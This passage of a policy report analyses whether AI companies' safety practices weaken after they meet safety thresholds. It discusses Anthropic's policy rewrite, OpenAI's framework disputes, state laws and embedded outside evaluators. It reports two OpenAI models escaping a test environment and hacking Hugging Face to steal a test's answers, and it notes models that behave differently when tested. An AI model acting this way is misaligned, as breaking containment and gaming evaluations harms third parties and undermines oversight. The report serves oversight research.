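Anthropic's main reason for the February rewrite was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that commitments binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

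Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. He wrote that he had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think it had led to any unreasonable decisions. He also said that RAND Level 5, the highest standard of security, was not currently possible, and that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

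OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic named its competitors as the reason for changing its policy, which is more direct evidence about competition than most of the industrial cases offer. The investigators of Flight 261, for example, did not blame competition for the longer intervals. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain Anthropic's change, since the company went on to raise more than $81 billion when it went public that November.

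A company's stated reason can still differ from its real one, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that it wanted to grow faster. Unattainable standards may also have mattered as much as rivals did. But the two reasons are connected, because a company without competitors could wait until someone invented the safeguards those standards required, without falling behind.

Williams and Freund were at first concerned by the rewrite but became more positive. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, while a report admitting high risk is easy to ignore. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without adding the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a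 promise it would not keep.

They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay is consistent with the company's argument that it can't solve the problem alone.

On 18 November 2026, the day before the flotation, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a harsher criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart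 and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct about the pause. "Quietly" is harder to defend, because the company announced version 3.0 publicly, explained its reasons and logs every revision. The statement also doesn't identify any safeguard that Anthropic stopped carrying out. It criticizes the company for approving looser commitments and for selling itself as safe while doing so, but it isn't evidence of decay.

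### A threshold that kept moving

It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold, as with Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic had two of these until February 2026. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to produce a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

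On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower threshold. It admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the lower threshold in version 3.0.

The timing looks bad, but two points count in Anthropic's favour. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite for about a year, so the company did not devise it in those two weeks. Anthropic had also already promised a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Producing that report involved much of the work that the abolished threshold would have required.

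Anthropic has revised the remaining threshold twice since then. A company now crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training that normally becomes nine times more effective each year would have to become about 81 (9²) times more effective in a year. The July revision added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. AI could therefore be doing a great deal of the research without triggering the threshold. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and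 that it had proved hard to define.

In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that an outside evaluator with access to the full report calculated 1.97 from the same figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold improvement and a factor of two to an 81-fold improvement. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to mean much.

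On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold on its own. The next day it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

The policy now requires Anthropic to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, and publish its findings for at least one outside expert to review. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a well-resourced state could not steal their models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require RAND Level 4 security. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard itself.

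The November decision is the first real test of the new policy, and it is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest about reaching a threshold when it doesn't have to pause as a result. The critics' complaint fits equally well, because the company crossed one of its most serious thresholds and did not have to stop.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic rewrote its rule before the rule required a pause. Critics allege that OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early February 2026, broke a rule that was still in force.

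It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and action against misuse, according to Fortune (2026).

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

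OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. OpenAI's tests and internal experts found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company said it was confident it had complied with California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who did not find the wording ambiguous.

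OpenAI has to be right on two separate questions to be in the clear:

| | Model lacked long-range autonomy | Model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required only with autonomy | No breach | Breach if the safeguards were missing |
| Safeguards required for every High model | Breach if the safeguards were missing | Breach if the safeguards were missing |

The Midas Project disputed both points. It noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. As a precaution, OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills, which it couldn't confirm, but it didn't do the same for long-range autonomy, which it couldn't rule out.

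OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the framework before the release. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model. An interpretation adopted at release can loosen a rule as effectively as an amendment, without anyone approving a new text.

If the Midas Project is right, the case is closer to decoupling than to decay, because the safeguards never existed for this model. No public ruling has settled whether it is right.

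Google and xAI have released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary that includes safety results, in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. A late report denies outsiders the chance to object before release, but the company may still have run the tests on time.

### The Hugging Face breach

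In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Critics argued that this met the framework's definition of Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

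OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models were Critical, according to Nolan's July 2026 *Fortune* article on the breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they were, but he pointed out that the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels". The flaws used in the breach may not have been severe enough to qualify.

The breach also weakened the argument OpenAI had made in the earlier dispute, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could hardly say the same of the models in the breach, which reportedly worked on their own for days. Yet nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that decides which models to monitor by estimating their abilities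 will miss those it underestimates, even though they most need monitoring.

### Practices that grew stronger

OpenAI tightened its controls soon afterwards. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, was Critical in cybersecurity. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and put its largest training run on hold.

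Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, closing a gap that outside testers had also noticed. The monitoring is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed for a training run.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI accepted a ten-day delay, a real disadvantage in a race, though no rival had to do the same. This is the best public evidence that a safety threshold can change what a company does.

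The example is imperfect because OpenAI kept developing Astra under tighter controls, and critics could ask whether this counted as the promised halt. The company had also just suffered an embarrassing breach, and safety practice often improves after an accident. The test will be whether OpenAI still pays for the monitoring in a year or two, when memories of the breach have faded.

OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company says the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, which may be true, but two leading companies have now begun major rewrites as their models approached a serious threshold. OpenAI's new framework could be stricter, looser or a mixture.

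Anthropic has also strengthened some of its practices. One of its roadmap goals was to become better at finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system and compared the system's results with what outsiders found in tests of its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

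Anthropic itself set the goal, made the comparison and judged the result. It removed the goal from the roadmap less than two weeks after meeting it. The company has to remove goals at some point, or the list would never end, but a practice can also start to decay this way after a milestone. Attackers will find new methods, and a system that beat the outsiders in 2026 may not beat them in 2027. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether the system still beats them.

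### What outsiders can't check

The public record contains clear examples of approved loosening and some disputed lapses, but no proven case of decay. That absence is weak evidence that decay is rare, because outsiders have almost no way of seeing it. For example, they learned that OpenAI had left a powerful model unmonitored only after the model had attacked another company.

Outsiders can't always confirm whether a safety team exists, and when they can't, they have little hope of finding out whether it has become less thorough. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

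Anthropic's Risk Reports should help, because the company has to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or fell short of the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August describes in detail how the company monitors its own use of its models and the limitations of that monitoring. But Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy. It also commissions a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the safeguards worked. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter, but the company doesn't have to publish them.

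Each report also describes the company's models and safeguards on a particular date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A company could therefore tighten its safeguards for that date and relax them afterward. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a report every few months could not rule it out.

A company could settle much of this by publishing three monthly figures: the share of its internal AI activity that monitors covered, how long staff took to investigate alerts, and how often its safeguards caught a planted test case. Anthropic could publish these figures for its ASL-3 safeguards going back to May 2025. The figures would be hard to fake if an outsider planted the test cases without warning.

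## Whether the industrial evidence applies to AI companies in a race

Outsiders can't yet see whether safety practices are decaying at AI companies, so people who expect decay are arguing mostly from what happened at factories, hospitals and airlines. Their argument has four premises:

1. A company meets a safety threshold at a dated check, which shows only what it was doing at the time.
2. Safety practices lapse unless something renews them.
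3. Racing against rivals makes them lapse faster.
4. Present oversight of AI companies does not renew their practices enough.

If these claims are true, a threshold that a company met once gives outsiders only weak assurance that the company is still as safe as it was then, though it may be.

The argument doesn't need the premise about racing, because racing affects only how fast the assurance fades. Suppose each of a company's safeguards has a 2% chance of lapsing in any month. If nobody repairs them, about 22% will have lapsed after a year, or 39% if racing doubles the monthly chance. But if someone finds and repairs every lapse once a quarter, the expected share never rises above about 12%, even in the race, so at these rates a lack of oversight does more damage than racing.

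### Do new models bring new checks?

AI companies repeat some of their checks often. Drug plants used to wait about 500 days on average between FDA inspections, and a leading AI company may release several models in that time and test each one for dangerous capabilities. In California, developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release or modify an advanced model, according to Brookings, a think tank.

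These tests keep the record of what models can do fairly current, but they reveal much less about the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists three limits of testing only the finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many of these dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, much as a company may follow safety rules only around inspections.

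METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In July, Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. Better tests of Sol might have given more warning of what it could do, but they would not have shown how closely OpenAI was monitoring its own models.

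Releasing a new model doesn't automatically lead anyone to recheck security, staffing or internal monitoring. For example, an engineer given access to unreleased models in March for a two-week project may still have it in October, after three new models have passed their tests, because nobody checked the access list.

Checks on the company itself are possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. The assessment wasn't tied to a release, and METR saw the companies' most capable internal models. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered a single month, so like the earlier checks it applied only to a particular time. The first premise is therefore largely wrong about models' capabilities but mostly right about the safeguards around them.

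### Do practices lapse, and faster in a race?

The industrial evidence for lapses is good but not uniform. Drug plants tended to do worse the longer they went without an inspection, and hospital staff eventually used less hand sanitiser even while they were being monitored. But the larger Abu Dhabi hospital kept its scores high through three accreditation cycles, and California's random inspections seemed to reduce injuries for at least five years.

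A defender of the second premise could reply that the Abu Dhabi hospital renewed its practices by auditing its own records every month. But any lasting practice could be explained this way, because an organisation is always doing something that might count as renewal. The premise is testable only if its defenders say in advance what counts as renewal. For an AI company, a reasonable list would be an outside assessment, an internal audit by people who can stop the work, and a serious incident. Practices that stayed strong for several years without any of these would be evidence against the premise.

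AI companies also have an advantage over hospitals because software carries out many of their safeguards. A program that screens conversations for help with weapons keeps running when staff are tired or busy. Payment-card firms similarly kept up encryption much better than regular security testing, which people have to carry out. Decay at an AI company is therefore most likely in the work that people still do, such as investigating alerts, removing old access rights and updating the screening program when attackers find a way round it.

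The evidence on competition is more mixed. Garages with more rivals passed more polluting cars in emissions tests, and drug firms facing more competition had more serious recalls, but airline accidents kept falling after deregulation. None of these studies tested the third premise, that practices decline faster after a milestone when competition is stronger.

The evidence from AI companies is also mixed. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. But Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Both did so after a series of incidents with misbehaving models, so these cases may show how companies react to such incidents more than how they normally behave.

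Racing is the least certain of the four premises, because rivalry can also raise standards. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and proposed that other leading companies do the same. Two of his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, supported the idea, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

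### What the law requires after a threshold

Three sets of rules apply to AI companies whether or not they have just met a threshold. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Williams and Freund note that the Code's safety and security chapter makes the Act's requirements concrete.

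| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main continuing duties | Review the safety framework yearly; send the state quarterly risk summaries | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures | Assess the framework yearly; update reports on the most capable models every six months |
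| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the New York fines and says that both states' strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports the 72-hour deadline.

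These laws deal with some kinds of backsliding better than others. A Californian company whose staff stop following its framework is breaking the law, so SB 53 covers both decay and decoupling. Approved loosening is mostly legal. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. New York could eventually be stricter, because the RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

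The law also might not enforce a company's best-known promises. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. A breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the framework the law requires.

Incident reports help only if the company notices the incident and the law covers it. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model if it causes injury or major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also covers a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to those that cause harm and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. Narrowing the definition loses information, because near misses are usually more common than disasters. Madsen's airline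 data, for example, contained more than six incidents for every accident.

Customers won't see most of what California collects. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters. The state must start publishing anonymised yearly reports on incidents by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But so few companies build the most advanced models that officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to avoid identifying any of those companies.

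The American fines are also small for companies of this size. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company release a model ten days earlier, and that each day is worth $5 million. The company gains $50 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would hardly matter. In Europe, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, and a 10% chance of paying that would outweigh the gain. But a public finding that a company broke the law could cost it more than the fine, especially if it markets itself as safe.

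SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks may be its most useful part for detecting decay, because employees are there every day and may know if, for example, nobody has read the alerts for months. Factories with unions improved more between audits, possibly for a similar reason.

Even these state laws may not last, because an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

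### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies, where they have a chance to see what the laws leave companies to report themselves. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and it encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під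 капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR had much less freedom earlier, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it didn't remove anything.

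The deeper access soon led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had judged in August that it had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's view may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic gave other reasons.

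Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, so competition also limits what the public can learn about safety.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on 16 November that it would work with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary:

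- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve its staff and any extra access, and that it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI.
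- **METR** will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run and the agreed access, it chooses what to investigate.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

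Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

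Limits on talking to staff matter because employees often know about a lapse before it appears in any record. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Drug and aviation inspectors have a different mixture of strengths:

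| | Independence | Surprise | Frequency | Power to compel repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA at drug plants | Government employees | Usually no warning in the US, often some abroad | Typically every year or two | Can seek seizures and prosecutions |
| FAA at airlines and aircraft factories | Government employees, though sometimes too close to the company | Limited by regular contact | Dozens of audits a year at Boeing's Renton factory | Can fine companies and cap production |
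| METR at Anthropic | Unpaid, but there by invitation | Can look at internal tools without arranging a visit | Ongoing | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | There by invitation; OpenAI decides on access | Low, because OpenAI agrees what they will examine | Pilots, including one of six weeks and one of four months | None, though Transluce can complain to a board committee |

METR's access at Anthropic may be better than an FDA inspection for detecting lapses. Unannounced visits matter less when an evaluator can read last month's logs, because staff can't go back and follow a procedure they skipped. Agreeing on the scope in advance is more of a weakness, because the company then knows which practices nobody will examine.

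Independence is harder to judge. In September, before the terms were public, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff, was too close to the industry and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Spending months in the same office could strengthen those ties, and medical-device recalls were more common when the same FDA investigator made consecutive visits to a plant. METR could rotate its staff between companies, but the companies may worry that the staff would take their secrets with them.

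Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is close to the arrangement that produced so many false pollution readings in Gujarat. There is no evidence that Accenture has misreported anything, but it has a similar incentive to do so.

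None of these evaluators can force a company to repair anything, which is their biggest weakness, but they can sometimes persuade one to. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version as they had discussed. OpenAI also closed a gap in its monitoring that outside testers had noticed, though it had just had a serious breach.

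The laws and the evaluators could do more together than either can alone. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the worst plants. If METR published a finding that Anthropic wasn't following the framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general could act on it. But Anthropic can still end METR's access. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence. Until governments secure evaluators' access, the fourth premise is mostly right, because outsiders can find lapses at some companies but can't make sure that anyone fixes them.

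### The same safeguards on stronger models

Suppose a company meets its safety threshold in January, then releases four stronger models by December without changing its safeguards or rules. Its staff still follow every procedure.

An auditor who compared December with January would find no decline in practice, so the company has not backslid. Its protection relative to the hazard may still have fallen a long way. For example, imagine that people make 10,000 attempts a year to get help with a weapon, and the company's screening program blocks 99% of them. In January, the model gives dangerous help in 1% of the attempts that get through, and each later model doubles that share. (The figures are invented.)

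| Model | Share of attempts blocked | Unblocked attempts that get dangerous help | Dangerous successes per year | Share to block to keep successes at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 99% | 1% | 1 | 99% |
| First new model | 99% | 2% | 2 | 99.5% |
| Second | 99% | 4% | 4 | 99.75% |
| Third | 99% | 8% | 8 | 99.88% |
| Fourth | 99% | 16% | 16 | 99.94% |

The program lets through 1 in 100 attempts in December, the same share as in January, but the yearly rate of dangerous successes is 16 times as high. To keep that rate from rising, the company would have had to cut the share to 1 in 1,600.

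Older industries have milder versions of this problem. Alaska Airlines' wear checks, for example, did not become more frequent when its planes flew more.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. Those tests were no longer enough, even though nobody had run them less carefully than before. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

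Safety thresholds are meant to handle growing hazards by requiring stronger safeguards at each level, but protection can still weaken between levels, and the next level may be undefined. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond its current models' capabilities, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic considered planning further ahead too rigid.

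A company could reasonably object that a stronger model isn't always more dangerous. The new model may be better at refusing harmful requests, so the same screening program has less to catch. Defences outside the company may also have improved, for example because software makers have fixed flaws that a model could have exploited. These are good reasons to keep the same safeguards if the company has measured the effects and published the results.

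The answer also depends on what the company promised. A company that leaves its screening program unchanged has kept a promise to run that program, but it may have broken a promise to keep the risk low. Anthropic's commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections is closer to the first kind of promise, so an auditor could confirm that the company had kept it even while the risk was growing.

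### Few companies and no agreed measure

The FDA has thousands of drug plants to compare, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. Suppose six of them raced hard and each had a 40% chance of a serious lapse in a year, while the other six each had a 20% chance. There would be about a 32% chance that the racing companies had no more lapses than the others that year. In reality, the leading companies are all racing, so researchers have no good comparison group.

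The small number of AI companies also helps, because journalists, watchdogs and rivals can follow each one closely. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework line by line and object within days of a release, which nobody could do for every drug plant. But outsiders mostly catch broken public promises, and would usually miss internal lapses such as staff no longer reading alerts.

AI companies also write their own standards, which gives them a reason to promise only what they expect to deliver. The industrial evidence somewhat supports voluntary promises. American factories were more likely to keep commitments they made without an explicit threat, though close attention from regulators also helped.

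A harder problem is that nobody agrees on how to measure whether an AI company has become less safe. Researchers can check drug inspections against recalls and airline practices against accidents, but Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass the test. She worries that people are talking about audits before companies have made claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

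An auditor can still check whether a company did what it said it would. But the auditor could find perfect compliance with safeguards that don't work, and there might be no recall or accident from which outsiders could learn this. Anthropic's removal of so much of METR's evidence is therefore more serious, because experts who disagree about how to measure a danger need to see the evidence others rely on.

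Slowing down together may also be legally risky for companies. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

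In the race model, the obvious solution is for competitors to agree to stay careful, but the subscribers claim such an agreement is illegal. A government could instead impose the same limit on every company, as the FAA does when it orders every airline with a certain plane to inspect it for cracks. Even without a law or an agreement, each company can still keep its own monitors running and fix the problems they detect.
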